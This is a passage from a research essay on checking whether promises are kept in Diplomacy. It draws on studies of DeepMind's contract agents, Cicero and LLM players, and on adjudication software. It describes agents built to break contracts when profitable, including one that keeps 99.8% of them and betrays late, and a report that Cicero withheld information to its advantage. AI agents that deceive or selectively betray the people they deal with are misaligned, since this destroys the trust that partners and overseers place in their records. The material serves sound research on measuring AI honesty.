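### Contracts between negotiating programs

*Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (2022), by Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind, uses nearly the same definition for agents that negotiate without natural language. It defines a contract between players *i* and *j* as a pair *D* = (*R*ᵢ, *R*ⱼ). *A*ᵢ is the set of all actions open to player *i* in the coming turn, with each action covering all of the player's units, and *R*ᵢ is the subset that the contract permits. Any other action in *A*ᵢ violates the contract, so *R*ᵢ is the satisfying set of player *i*'s side of the deal. If a player has several contracts, its permitted actions are those that all of them allow.

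An example agreement both forbids and requires moves. One player may not move its unit in Ruhr to Burgundy and must move its unit in Piedmont to Marseilles. In return, the other player must move its unit in Brest to Gascony.

The experiments used two much simpler kinds of contract. A Peace contract permits many actions, but neither player may try to enter a province the other occupies, enter or hold a supply centre the other owns, or help anyone else do so. The other kind fixes every order of both players for the next turn, leaving each player only one permitted action.

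The agents began as programs that played well without communicating. Kramár and colleagues let them simulate the next turn under different contracts and propose ones that would benefit both sides. When the agents had to honour fully specified contracts, those that could negotiate won up to 2.49 times as often as those that could not. When they had to honour Peace contracts, the negotiating agents won up to 56% more often.

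The researchers then removed the obligation to comply and introduced three kinds of deviating agent:

- A Simple Deviator agrees to contracts and then chooses its orders as if it had none.
- A Conditional Deviator assumes that its partner will comply. It compares the best action it can find with the best one that respects its contracts, and breaks them if it expects to gain.
- A Learned Deviator honours its contracts until the immediate gain from a breach is large enough and the others' ability to retaliate is small enough. From then on it behaves like a Conditional Deviator.

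Simple Deviators beat the honest negotiators, and Conditional Deviators won two or three times as often as the honest negotiators. Breaking contracts became much less attractive when the other agents reacted to it. Binary Negotiators, one type of defensive agent, stopped making deals with any agent that had broken one with them. Sanctioning Agents, another type, spent the rest of the game trying to lower the offender's chance of winning as well as raise their own. When Sanctioning Agents were in the majority, they won more often than Conditional Deviators.

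The Learned Deviator was the exception, but only narrowly. Against six Sanctioning Agents, its best version won 1.7% more often than they did with Peace contracts and 1.0% more often with fully specified ones. It honoured 99.8% of its Peace contracts and 99.7% of the fully specified ones. When it broke a contract, it did so late, on average in turn 82 of games that lasted 101 turns under Peace contracts, and it won slightly more than half of those games.

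A list of kept promises does not by itself show that a player is trustworthy. The Learned Deviator scored 99.8%, and the agents could detect every violation without error because the contracts were formal from the start. But its designers had tuned it to betray partners when it was most profitable, so a partner who relied on its record would have been wrong when it mattered most.

The Simple Deviator ignores its contracts but will still satisfy some of them by chance, especially Peace contracts, which allow many different orders. In those turns, its orders match its promises even though the promises did not influence its choice of orders.

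To tell whether a conversation influenced a player, a researcher needs to know what the player would have done without it. Wongkamjan and colleagues' measure of persuasion partly addresses this. It counts a suggestion as persuasive if it appears in the recipient's final orders but not in the moves the recipient planned before the talks. By this measure, people succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, while Cicero succeeded in 10.9% of its attempts to persuade people. The same comparison could be applied to promises, where it would distinguish a Germany that had always intended to support France from one that added the support after agreeing to it.

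### How the simple rule performed in 24 games

Wongkamjan and colleagues' study is the main test of order matching on real conversations. Each of its 24 games had two to four human players, recruited from Diplomacy forums and paid at least $70 a game, with copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. Games typically lasted 14 movement turns of ten minutes each. Cicero won 20 of the games. The humans and the copies of Cicero sent 27,665 messages in total.

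The program translated each message into abstract meaning representation, a notation that reduces a sentence to its basic actions and participants. It then extracted the promised moves and applied the formula.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Flagged as broken commitments | Rate per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.57% |
| Cicero to human | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% |
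| Human to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| Human to human | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

These are rates per message, and most messages contain no promise, so they do not show what share of promises players broke.

To check the program, experts judged a sample of 4,792 messages. The program and the experts agreed on 20 broken commitments. The program raised 19 false alarms and missed eight cases that the experts had found. Its precision, the share of its flags that were correct, was 20 out of 39, or 0.51. Its recall, the share of true cases that it found, was 20 out of 28, or 0.71. Neither the program nor the experts marked the remaining 4,745 messages, so overall accuracy would be very high but would be a poor measure of how well the program detects broken commitments.

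Both figures are imprecise because there are so few positive cases. If the messages were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 0.36 to 0.66 for precision and 0.53 to 0.85 for recall. It is also slightly unclear what the experts were marking, since the paper says in one place that they were marking lies, and a broken commitment isn't necessarily a lie.

Errors on this scale probably don't explain why Cicero appears to break fewer commitments than people do, if they are spread evenly. The program wrongly flagged about 0.4% of the messages that the experts considered innocent. At that rate, about 28 of the 53 flags on Cicero's messages to people and about nine of the 35 flags on messages between people would be false. Removing these false flags would widen the gap. The result would be in doubt if false alarms were much more common in human messages. That is possible, because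 Wongkamjan and colleagues partly blame the low precision on the difficulty of parsing complex English, and they don't report the errors separately for each type of sender.

Many of the false alarms, including the one for the message about Serbia, came from the translation step rather than the formula. Short replies such as "Sure" caused others, because the software sometimes generated an invalid move to go with them. When the player did not make that move, the formula reported a breach, although nobody had promised the move.

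Some of the misses occurred because the program looked back only one message, so it could not follow agreements that players built up over a longer exchange. In one conversation, France and Germany agreed to demilitarise their border, including Ruhr, while discussing a joint campaign against England. Germany then moved into Ruhr. A list of forbidden orders would easily catch this move, but only if the software first identified the provinces the agreement covered.

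The program also missed betrayed alliances, such as Italy's with Turkey, because they involve no specific order it could search for. Satisfying sets can't be used to check an alliance until someone has decided which orders it rules out.

### Players' own labels are a poor substitute

It might seem simpler to use the marks that players put on their own messages and skip the orders. Wongkamjan and colleagues compared the marks with expert labels on 1,611 messages from four games:

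| | Expert: lie | Expert: not a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Sender marked it as a lie | 3 | 72 |
| Sender did not mark it as a lie | 13 | 1,523 |

Players admitted to 75 lies and the experts found 16, but only three messages were in both groups. The two sets of labels match on 95% of messages, almost entirely because players and experts both marked few messages as lies. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, is about 0.05, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

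Recipients did no better. They suspected 289 of 1,868 messages, and the experts considered five of those to be lies. They missed another seven.

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that human lie annotations are not always correct. This seems fair for recipients' annotations but only partly right for senders', because senders know better than any expert whether they meant what they said. Many of the 72 admitted lies that the experts rejected may have been real lies about things the experts couldn't verify. *Should I Trust You?* offers some support. In an earlier collection of 12 games, players marked 842 messages as lies, and the researchers classified only 286 of them as about moves. In some of the others, players feigned loyalty, gave false excuses or withheld information.

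In the 13 cases in the other direction, the players may instead have been sincere and later changed their minds. France marked its promise to keep Burgundy clear as true, and England did the same with its statement about holding London, but both then gave orders that broke their word. A player's mark should therefore be treated as evidence of sincerity and should not overrule the verdict based on the orders.

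## Finding out why a promised order failed

If Germany promises to support France's move into Belgium and the move fails, a verdict of kept or broken does not explain why. Germany may have ordered the right support but had it cut by an English attack, France may have moved the wrong army, or Germany may have mistyped a province. France needs to know which of these happened before it trusts Germany again, and a researcher needs to know before reporting how often agents let each other down.

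A checker can start with the result code, which narrows down what went wrong but rarely shows who was responsible. To find that out, the checker has to read the other players' orders and sometimes the conversation.

| Record for the promised order | What to look up next | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| cut | Who attacked the supporting unit | Usually a third party, but the promisee if it attacked its own helper |
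| bounce | Which units stopped the move, and what stopped those units | The player whose unit is at the end of that chain |
| void | The supported unit's order and what the two players agreed | The promisee if its move departed from the agreement, the promiser if its support did |
| dislodged | Who attacked the unit and who supported the attack | Usually a third party |
| no convoy, or disrupted | The orders of the fleets on the route | A fleet's owner if it never ordered the convoy, an attacker if it broke the convoy up |
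| No code and no entry in the order history | The text the player submitted | A faulty order, or no order at all |
| A different order | The submitted text and the conversation | The promiser, by choice or by mistake |

### Cuts, dislodgements and bounces

The code "cut" does not identify the attacker, so a checker has to search the orders for moves into the supporter's province. Some software records the attacker itself. For example, *Diplomacy.OrderResolution*, part of a Haskell adjudicator, lists the units responsible for each bounce and each cut support, but not for a void support.

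The attacker is usually a third party, but it can be the promisee. Suppose Germany agrees to use its army in Ruhr to support the French army from Picardy into Belgium, and France also orders its army in Burgundy to attack Ruhr. The French attack cuts the German support, even though Germany kept its promise. Germany cannot cut its own support by attacking Ruhr itself, but it can ask another power to attack.

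When two powers attack the same supporter, the record contains only one "cut". DPjudge, a program that runs Diplomacy games online, stops checking a support once it has marked it as cut. Without one of the attacks, the other would still have cut the support, so a checker should list both attackers.

The same search works for a dislodged unit. While the Python engine resolves a turn, it keeps a list of dislodged units and the provinces their attackers came from. But *diplomacy.engine.game*, the engine's documentation, lists only the game state, messages, orders and results in a phase's saved history. If nobody logged the list of dislodged units, the attackers have to be identified from the orders. If a promised move bounced and an enemy then dislodged the unit, both events need explaining, but only the bounce explains why the promised move failed.

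Bounces have more varied causes. For example, the rule that a power's support cannot help to dislodge its own unit can spoil a friendly deal. Suppose France agrees to let Germany have Burgundy. France's army in Picardy supports the German move from Munich, but France forgets to order its other army out of Burgundy. The German move then bounces because the French support doesn't count against the French army there.

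The cause of a bounce can also be further back in a chain of failed moves. In the rulebook's example from the opening section, the German fleet in Kiel cannot enter Berlin because the German army there has failed to enter Prussia. The Russian army that had promised to leave Prussia stopped it. A checker who looks only at the unit in the fleet's way will wrongly conclude that Germany blocked itself. The search should continue until it reaches a unit that did not bounce.

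### Missing and broken convoys

DPjudge gives an army the code "no convoy" both when an ally never ordered the convoy and when an enemy dislodged the ally's fleet. The fleet's order shows which happened. If the ally ordered the matching convoy, they kept their promise.

One fleet's failure explains why a convoyed army did not move only if the army had no other route open. The Alexandrian's *Diplomacy*, a revision of the rules with notes on their history, describes a loophole in the 1971 version, under which an army could not move if an attack disrupted even one of its possible routes. A foreign power could therefore stop a convoy by ordering its own fleet to convoy the same army by another route and arranging for that fleet to be dislodged. A later edition closed the loophole by letting the army move unless attacks had disrupted every route.

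If the promise was to provide the convoy, the relevant code is the fleet's. "Void" means the army did not give the matching order, so the promisee is usually responsible. "Disrupted" or "dislodged" indicates that an attacker caused the failure.

### Two void supports that look the same

Suppose Germany and France agree that the army in Burgundy will move to Belgium with support from Ruhr. England sends its fleet to Belgium, and all other units hold. The agreement can go wrong in two ways:

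| | France moves the wrong army | Germany supports the wrong army |
|---|---|---|
| German order | A Ruh S A Bur–Bel | A Ruh S A Pic–Bel |
| French orders | A Pic–Bel, A Bur holds | A Bur–Bel, A Pic holds |
| Code for the German army | void | void |
| What happens in Belgium | France and England bounce, one against one | France and England bounce, one against one |
| Germany's promise | Kept | Broken |
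| Who caused the failure | France | Germany |

No unit changes place in either case, and the German army gets the same code. Telling the two cases apart requires comparing both players' orders with the agreement. The program cannot do this, because it checks whether the support matches the French order and has no record of the agreement.

Only the last agreement before the deadline counts. If France wrote "coming from Picardy instead" and Germany accepted, then France kept the agreement and Germany broke it by supporting Burgundy. If Germany never answered, and perhaps never read the message, its support is hard to call a breach.

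A support marked "void" may also have been attacked. DPjudge marks mismatched supports before it looks for attacks, and it never marks a void support as cut. If England had also attacked Ruhr from Holland, the code in the first column would still be "void", even though the attack would have cut the support had France moved the right army. So France's change of plan explains the code but may not explain the loss of Belgium. Other software may record both problems, since *diplomacy.engine.game* gives an example of a unit with both "cut" and "void" codes.

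### When the engine throws the order out

An invalid order leaves much less evidence than a void support, because the Python engine normally drops it from the record. The following examples show how the engine handles different order texts from Germany, assuming France moves from Burgundy as agreed and Paris is empty.

| What Germany submits | What the engine does | What the saved record contains |
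|---|---|---|
| A Ruh S Bur - Bel | Adds the missing "A" for the French army | The promised support |
| A Ruh S A Pic - Bel | Accepts it | A support for Picardy, with the code "void" |
| A Ruh S A Par - Bel | Rejects it because there is no army in Paris | Nothing for Ruhr |
| A Mun S A Bur - Bel, and no order for Ruhr | Rejects it because Munich does not border Belgium | Nothing for Munich or Ruhr |
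| No order for Ruhr | Nothing | Nothing for Ruhr |
| A Ruh H | Accepts it | A hold |

If a player types Picardy instead of Burgundy, the mistake is visible in the saved record, but typing Paris leaves no trace. The record shows whether a player deliberately wrote a hold or had an order dropped, but it can't show whether a player tried to help and failed or never tried.

When Paquette's code rejects an order, it adds the reason to an error list, with different messages for a unit that belongs to someone else, a supported unit that does not exist and a destination out of the supporter's reach. This list is temporary and is not included in the phase history, so it has to be logged too.

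Other programs handle the same mistakes differently. For example, when a support order names a unit that does not exist, DPjudge either changes the order to a hold or marks it void, depending on a game option.

The Diplomacy Adjudicator Test Cases (DATC) specify what should happen on the board, not what a program should write in its log, so they do not remove these differences. In test case 6.B.5, for example, a French fleet on the north coast of Spain supports an attack on the Gulf of Lyon, which the fleet cannot reach from there. The attack should fail. Paquette's engine rejects the support in advance, so the fleet holds and the attack fails. Another program could mark the support void and pass the same test.

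Players have also disagreed about what a unit with an impossible order is doing. An article in Diplomacy World, a magazine about the game, describes a case where a player ordered an army from Sweden to Kiel without a fleet to carry it, while an army in Norway supported it in place. Bruce Linsey argued in 1984 that the army in Sweden counted as holding, so the support worked. The article objects that the rulebook of the time said only that such a unit "stands", which might not mean the same thing. The current rulebook has the unit hold. Someone checking a promise of support in an old postal game may need to find out how that game's referee read the rule.

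### Why the original text matters

Logging the submitted text beside the accepted order is useful because the engine rejects some orders and corrects others. If a player supports a fleet's move from Gascony to the south coast of Spain, Paquette's code changes the support to the north coast, which is the only coast the fleet can reach. DPjudge replaces every place name it recognises with its own abbreviation. These corrections help the players but remove evidence of how often each player makes mistakes.

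The accepted order may even be a referee's guess. *Diplomacy Rulesets*, a list of house rules, includes the option of carrying out the order the player intended to write. In a group that uses this option, Germany's misspelled support works, and the accepted order doesn't show the misspelling.

A model may also make several attempts at one order. The software in *Democratizing Diplomacy* prompts a model again after an invalid order and substitutes a hold only if that fails. A log of only the last attempt could omit a first attempt that named the promised support. The most useful log records every attempt with its time, any error messages, the accepted order, and the program's version and settings.

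Once this text is available, two awkward cases need to be settled. If Germany misspells "Belgium" in an otherwise correct support order, it tried to do exactly what it promised, and calling the promise broken would misdescribe its choice. Such orders should have their own label, perhaps "attempted but invalid", so that a reader can see how the rates change when these cases count as kept or as broken. The second case is a promise that Germany's army in Munich will support the move to Belgium. Germany can submit that order word for word and the engine will reject it, because Munich does not border Belgium and the promise was impossible from the start. France could have seen this on the map, but the promise was still of no use to it.

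### Telling a slip from a pretended slip

Supporting Picardy instead of Burgundy is a convenient way for Germany to betray France, because the order is legal, the support fails, and Germany can apologise for a typing error. Wongkamjan and colleagues pointed out that such an apology can be a lie. The promise is broken either way, but Germany deceived France only if it gave the wrong order deliberately.

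A promised order can fail because of an honest mistake. In *Question about support*, a post on a Diplomacy forum, a player says they had believed that a unit ordered to move could still receive support to hold its original province. Someone with that belief could promise to protect Burgundy while France moved out of it, submit the support in good faith and get a void result. Mistakes can also go unnoticed in orders sent by e-mail. *Syntax for Orders*, a guide to one e-mail system, explains that the system can find some errors in orders sent in advance only when it processes the turn. Until then, the player's status is "orders have been received", even if the orders contain mistakes.

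The orders alone cannot settle the question, because a deliberate "A Ruh S A Pic–Bel" and an accidental one are the same string of characters. Other evidence can make one explanation more likely:

- Earlier versions of the order. If Germany first submitted the correct support and changed it to the wrong one a minute before the deadline, a typing error becomes less likely, though Germany may have become confused about which army was moving.
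- Messages to others. A private assurance to England that France would not get into Belgium is probably the best evidence of intent that a game can offer.
- The conversation with France. If France had discussed both armies, mixing them up is easy. If Germany wrote "from Burgundy" in its last message, it is harder to believe.
- The player's other mistakes. Real slips should harm the player's own plans as well as those of its allies. If Germany's own attacks always have correct support and only its allies' attacks suffer, the pattern is suspicious.

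That last comparison needs care with language models. The order-writing instructions in *Democratizing Diplomacy* give a model a list of possible orders that includes supports for its own units but not for other powers' units. Because the model has to work out the allied supports itself, it may well make more mistakes with them, even when trying to keep a promise. The engine rejected 6–14% of all orders in that study. A fair comparison would include allied supports in the list.

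The same software provides better evidence of why a promise was broken than a human player's apology. After the negotiations, it asks each model to summarise the moves it has agreed to and to state whether it intends to fulfil them. It also warns the model that the full conversation will not be available when orders are written. If the summary lists Burgundy and the order lists Picardy, a slip is the more likely explanation. If the summary already lists Picardy, the model may have misread the agreement. If the summary states an intention to let France down and the orders do so, that is strong evidence that the model broke its promise deliberately, even though a model's written reasons are an imperfect guide to why it acts.

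Researchers can also rerun the model many times on exactly the same inputs. If 49 of 50 runs produce the Burgundy order, the Picardy order was probably a random slip. If nearly every run produces the Picardy order, chance is not the explanation, but the model could still be either confused or dishonest. Without any of this evidence, the promise should be labelled "broken, intention unknown".

### Re-running the turn with the promised order

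To find out whether Germany's breach hurt France, a checker can re-run the turn with Germany's promised order in place of the one it submitted and all other orders unchanged.

Let *o* be the list of accepted orders from all seven players, and let *o*′ be the same list with the promised order put in. Let *R* be the result the promise was meant to bring about, with a value of 1 if it occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The breach is pivotal if

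*R*(*o*′) ≠ *R*(*o*).

In the Belgian example, *R* is 1 if a French army occupies Belgium at the end of the turn. A checker should define *R* before running the test. Changing an order nearly always changes some result code, so if any difference counted, almost every breach would be pivotal.

The table shows the test applied to four versions of the turn. In each, France orders its army from Burgundy to Belgium, and units not mentioned hold.

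| What Germany and England actually order | Belgium in the game | Belgium with the promised support | Pivotal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruhr holds. England attacks Belgium from the North Sea and Ruhr from Holland | Empty | Empty | No |
| Ruhr holds. England attacks only Belgium | Empty | French | Yes |
| Ruhr holds. England attacks neither | French | French | No |
| Ruhr moves to Belgium. England attacks neither | Empty | French | Yes |

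In the first version, the English army's attack on Ruhr from Holland would have cut the promised support. In the second, England does not attack Ruhr, so the support would have succeeded and France would have entered Belgium. Germany's decision to hold therefore changed the result only in the second version.

Germany submitted the same order in the first three versions, so it broke the promise in all three. The test measures only what the breach changed, which depends partly on luck.

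The Python engine has the functions needed for the test, and *diplomacy.engine.game* describes them. A researcher can proceed as follows:

1. Load the saved phase into a new game with `set_phase_data`.
2. Resolve it without changes, using `process`, and confirm that the results match those of the original game. If they don't, the settings or the saved orders are wrong.
3. Load the phase again and use `set_orders` to replace the promiser's order for the relevant unit.
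4. Resolve the turn and read the new position from the game itself. The data that `process` returns describe the board before the turn.

Some broken promises could have been kept by more than one order, so there is more than one possible replacement to test. Suppose Germany promised to support "a French army" into Belgium and two French armies could move there. Supporting either would keep the promise, but only one support matches the move France ordered. A checker can run both and report that the breach was pivotal for one of them. If Germany broke a promise to stay out of Burgundy, the obvious replacement is a hold, although other orders might have been equally acceptable. It seems best to change as few orders as possible and state which replacement was used.

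Running the whole turn is safer than working out the change by hand, because the cause of a failure can be far away on the board, as in Kruijswijk's convoy example from the opening section. A German army in Holland supports an attack from Ruhr on Belgium. An English army sailing from Yorkshire will cut that support if it arrives. It depends on a convoy by the English fleet in the North Sea, which a Russian fleet is attacking with support from Norway. Another German army is sailing from Denmark to attack Norway.

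Kruijswijk uses these orders to show that one must judge the convoy before judging the support from Holland. Under the ordinary rules, the German attack on Norway cuts the Russian support, so the English fleet survives and the English army reaches Holland. Germany's attack on Norway therefore causes Germany to lose its support for the attack on Belgium, several provinces away.

DPjudge's published steps give the opposite result because they never allow a convoyed army to cut a support for or against a convoying fleet. The Russian attack succeeds, the English army does not move, and the support from Holland stands. Cases like this are rare, but they are a good reason to use the program that ran the original game. Two programs that pass the DATC can still disagree, because the tests have changed too. jDip's *DATC Compliance Statement* claims compliance with version 2.4 and the 2000 rulebook,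 while webDiplomacy has announced version 3.0 of the tests, updated for the 2023 rules.

### Where the re-run can mislead

Keeping the other orders fixed is mostly justified within a turn, because England could not have reacted to a German support order it had not seen. The assumption is weaker for messages sent before the orders. If Germany told England that it was abandoning France, England may have attacked because of that message. If Germany had meant to keep its promise, it would not have sent the message, and England might have ordered something else.

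The test also leaves out what France might have done without the promise. In the first version of the turn, where England attacks both Belgium and Ruhr, Germany's hold is not pivotal. But France has an army in Picardy that could have supported the move from Burgundy. With that support, France would have entered Belgium with a strength of two against one, whatever happened in Ruhr. France may have left the army idle because it was relying on Germany, in which case the promise lost France the province even though breaking it did not change the result. A second run with the support from Picardy added would show this possible loss, but it should stay separate from the main test because it relies on a guess about what France would have ordered.

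For language models, researchers can partly replace such guesses with repeated trials. *Democratizing Diplomacy* tests prompts and persuasion with a method called Critical State Analysis, which replays one phase of a game 30 to 120 times and lets the models choose again each time. The paper doesn't apply the method to broken promises, but suppose researchers replayed the Belgian turn 100 times from the end of the negotiations, and in 60 runs England attacked Belgium but left Ruhr alone. If France moved from Burgundy every time, a German hold would have denied France Belgium in 60% of the runs. That figure describes the risk Germany imposed on France better than a single re-run does, because it doesn't depend on what England happened to do in one game.

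Neither method measures damage in later turns. For example, France may hold Belgium in Spring and lose it in Fall because Germany's army was in the wrong place. Once the position changes, every player's later orders might change too, so there is no longer a fixed list of orders to keep.

A move can also fail because of two broken promises when neither breach is pivotal on its own. Suppose Germany promises that its army in Ruhr will support France's move to Belgium, and England promises France that its army will stay in Holland. Instead, the German army holds, the English army attacks Ruhr, and the English fleet moves to Belgium. Changing only the German order to the promised support doesn't help France, because the English attack cuts that support. Keeping only the English army in Holland doesn't help either, because Germany still isn't supporting the move. If both players had kept their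 promises, France would have taken Belgium.

The remedy is to re-run the adjudication for every combination of the broken promises that concern the same result. Two breaches need three re-runs and five need 31, which a program can easily handle. Germany's and England's breaches should then be recorded as jointly pivotal.

The reverse problem occurs when two allies each withhold a support and either support alone would have saved the province. The test marks both breaches as pivotal, which is correct for each ally, but France lost only one province. Counting lost provinces instead of pivotal breaches avoids counting the same loss twice.

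## Judging orders that keep the promise and harm the ally

Re-running a turn shows how much a broken promise harmed the promisee. A kept promise can also harm the promisee, occasionally more than a breach would have. In the Belgian position, Germany can give France exactly the support it promised and send its other army into the province France leaves.

### The support that empties Burgundy

Germany has promised that its army in Ruhr will support the French move from Burgundy to Belgium. England wants Belgium too, but nobody attacks Ruhr.

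| Power | Accepted order | Result code |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | A Ruh S A Bur–Bel | none |
| Germany | A Mun–Bur | none |
| France | A Bur–Bel | none |
| France | A Pic holds | none |
| England | F Nth–Bel | bounce |
| England | A Hol holds | none |

The French army beats the English fleet by two to one and enters Belgium. That leaves Burgundy empty, and the German army from Munich takes it. Germany passes every check described so far, since it submitted the promised order, the support worked and France got Belgium.

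But Germany's advance depended on that support. The next table shows the result of each combination of German orders if France and England give the same orders as before.

| | Munich holds | Munich moves to Burgundy |
|---|---|---|
| Ruhr supports France | France takes Belgium, and Burgundy is empty | France takes Belgium, and Germany takes Burgundy |
| Ruhr holds | France bounces and stays in Burgundy | France bounces and stays in Burgundy, so the German move bounces too |

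Germany had to keep its promise for the attack to work. Otherwise, the French army would have bounced off the English fleet, stayed where it was and blocked the army from Munich.

Burgundy is not a supply centre, but it borders two, Paris and Marseilles. If all this happens in Spring, the French army in Picardy can cover Paris in the Fall but cannot reach Marseilles. The army in Belgium cannot reach Marseilles either, and it has to stay in Belgium until the end of the Fall turn for the centre to count. France could easily gain Belgium and lose Marseilles by the end of the year. *Should I Trust You?*, by Wongkamjan and colleagues, gives an example in which France believes a false Italian message, loses Burgundy to Germany and then loses Marseilles as well.

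Experienced players know this trick, and the *Library of Diplomacy Tactics*, an online collection of worked examples, describes a version in which Russia tells Austria that it is about to attack Turkey. Austria supports the Russian army's move from Ukraine to Sevastopol, which a Turkish fleet is contesting, and moves an army of its own to Galicia, next to Warsaw. Without the Austrian support, the Russian army might have bounced and been available to defend Warsaw on the next turn.

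Germany can do this without lying, simply by not mentioning Munich. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that Markus Zijlstra, one of Cicero's developers, observed related behavior in Cicero. Its training discouraged it from stating false plans, but it sometimes withheld messages or left out information when an honest answer would have put it at a disadvantage. A list of extracted promises won't reveal such omissions, because it contains only what players said.

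### Arranging for the support to fail

Germany can also keep its promise while making sure the support fails. A power cannot cut its own support, so Germany needs a partner. It orders A Ruh S A Bur–Bel as promised and privately asks England to attack Ruhr from Holland. The English attack bounces but cuts the support, and France and England then bounce in Belgium. Germany risks very little, because a single unsupported army cannot dislodge the army in Ruhr.

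If Germany orders the support it promised but prompts England to cut it, the orders and result codes are the same as if England had cut it on its own initiative. Only the messages can be used to distinguish the two cases, so a checker who finds a cut support should read what the promiser wrote to the attacker before the deadline.

A request alone does not prove that Germany caused the attack, because England may have planned it anyway. If the researchers recorded England's intended moves before the talks, they can check whether those moves already included the attack on Ruhr. They can also re-run the turn with the English army holding in Holland. In this case France then enters Belgium, so the attack changed the result. If England already planned to attack, or ignored the request, Germany's message is still good evidence of bad faith, but the request did France no harm.

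Sometimes the message is less explicit. Germany may only tell England that Ruhr will support France, leaving England to infer that attacking Ruhr would cut the support. Allies share plans for many innocent reasons, so a checker needs more evidence than this before concluding that Germany and England arranged the cut.

If Germany orders the promised support but arranges for another power to cut it, the promise should count as kept but harmful, because Germany's orders satisfy it. If Germany had promised to *try* to get France into Belgium, even "kept" would be doubtful, because Germany arranged for the move to fail.

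### Unwanted help and retreats

Other harmful orders look like help. In another example from the *Library of Diplomacy Tactics*, France has an army in Spain in Fall and must keep it there until the end of the turn to gain the centre. France also wants to keep Italy out of Marseilles, so it orders its armies in Spain and Burgundy to move there, expecting them to bounce. Italy supports the move from Spain. The army enters Marseilles, so France fails to gain Spain and cannot build a fleet in Marseilles. Italy could do this without breaking a promise not to attack Marseilles.

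The Alexandrian describes a 1971 loophole that once let a player keep a promise to convoy an ally's army but still strand the army, by ordering an extra convoy route and arranging for that route to fail.

A player can also respect a demilitarised zone in its movement orders and then retreat into it. Suppose Germany and France have agreed to keep Burgundy clear, the French army has left, and England now has armies in Holland and Belgium. England attacks Ruhr from Holland with support from Belgium and dislodges the German army, which retreats to Burgundy. A program that reads only movement orders will report that Germany kept the agreement.

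Whether Germany's retreat to Burgundy breaks the promise depends on the wording. "I won't move to Burgundy" arguably doesn't cover retreats, but "let's keep Burgundy clear" does. In the negotiation system behind *Agent Madoff*, players can agree not to *occupy* a province in a given season, and a unit that retreats there occupies it. Germany's options also matter. If Kiel was free, Germany chose Burgundy over a harmless alternative. If Burgundy was the only open province, Germany could only have avoided it by disbanding the army, which few allies would expect.

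Germany and England could even have planned the retreat together. Hoyt's *Malicious Support* explains how two allies can use an attack on one of them to move a unit forward. In a game on CompuServe, an early online service, Austria and Italy were fighting France, and an Austrian army stood in Gascony. Italy ordered its army in Marseilles to support a French attack on Gascony. If France had attacked, the Austrian army could have retreated into Paris, but the French player never made the attack. (Hoyt's order has the French army starting in Paris, which must be a slip for Burgundy, where his list of units puts it. A unit also cannot retreat to the province its attacker came from.)

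### Reading the promise more widely

To find orders that keep a promise but harm the ally, a checker can assess whether the promise implied more than it said, classify the orders as friendly or hostile, or estimate how much the ally lost. These tests give different results in many cases.

| Case | Wider reading of the promise | Friendly and hostile acts | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany supports France and takes Burgundy | Catches it if the talks implied that Burgundy was safe | Finds one act of each kind in the same season | Catches it |
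| Germany supports France and asks England to cut the support | Catches it if the checker finds the request | Misses it, because Germany looks friendly | Misses it unless the checker also changes England's order |
| Italy supports a French move that France wanted to bounce | Catches it only if Italy had promised something relevant | Misses it, because Italy looks friendly | Catches it |
| Germany retreats into Burgundy | Catches it if the promise covers retreats | Depends on whether a retreat counts as an invasion | Catches it if another retreat was better for France |

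The wider reading is often unnecessary, because the harmful order breaks a different promise on the list. If Germany and France had also agreed to a truce, Germany kept its promise of support but broke the truce. Players sometimes make broad promises explicitly. In one message from *Should I Trust You?*, Germany recommends a Russian move into Galicia and adds, "I promise not to interfere with this maneuver". This promise rules out every German order that would obstruct the move, and a checker can list those orders.

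The case is harder to judge when Germany has said only "I will support your move to Belgium". France cannot use the support without leaving Burgundy, so Germany is in effect asking France to leave it exposed. Germany would also give up little flexibility by staying out of Burgundy, since only one of the 16 German order sets that satisfy the promise sends the army in Munich there. On the other hand, France could see that army on the map and could have asked about it.

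The rest of the conversation should be enough to decide most cases. If the two players had been planning a joint campaign against England, a competent player in France's position would take the offer to mean that Germany was not about to invade. The same is true if Germany suggested the French move in the first place. If France and Germany were already fighting elsewhere and made a deal for one turn, the implication is much weaker.

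The wider reading is risky because it has no obvious limit. A checker who reads enough into a promise can call almost any disappointment a breach, and two checkers will read different things into the same promise. *Democratizing Diplomacy* goes some way toward the wider reading by counting "indirect violations" as broken promises. It seems safer to keep the narrow verdict and record the implied commitment separately, along with the message that supports it.

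### Friendly and hostile acts

A checker who ignores the promise altogether can still ask how two players treat each other. Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015), in *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, did this on a large scale, with 249 online games and 145,000 messages. They defined friendship and betrayal from the orders:

- Supporting another player's unit is an act of friendship.
- Invading another player's territory, or supporting that player's enemy, is an act of hostility.
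- Ambiguous acts don't count. For example, two players who move to the same empty province may be enemies, or allies keeping it empty on purpose.
- A stable friendship has at least two consecutive, reciprocated acts of friendship and spans at least three seasons, with no gap of more than five seasons between friendly acts.
- A betrayal is a stable friendship that ends with at least two hostile acts. The betrayer is the player who commits the first.

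Niculae and colleagues studied whether players' messages gave any warning of betrayal. They matched each friendship that ended in betrayal with one that didn't, of similar length and at a similar stage of the game. This produced 663 seasons from friendships that ended in betrayal and 712 from those that lasted. In their messages, future betrayers were more positive than players in the lasting friendships and planned less than their victims did.

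A model using only the language of the messages identified friendships that would end in betrayal with 57% accuracy, when chance was 52%. In a separate test, a model trying to pick out the last friendly season before the betrayal reached an F1 score of 0.31 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). Both results were better than chance, but too weak to justify a verdict on a single promise.

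Niculae and colleagues also say that the models did better than the victims, who failed to see the betrayal coming. Their choice of cases makes this less impressive, because a player who saw the danger and stopped cooperating would not have stayed in a friendship long enough to count as a victim.

Coding orders is more useful for checking promises because it doesn't require interpreting the messages and can detect a broken alliance even when the players never named a move. A long run of mutual support is also good evidence for the wider reading, since France has more reason to think Burgundy is safe after two years of German help.

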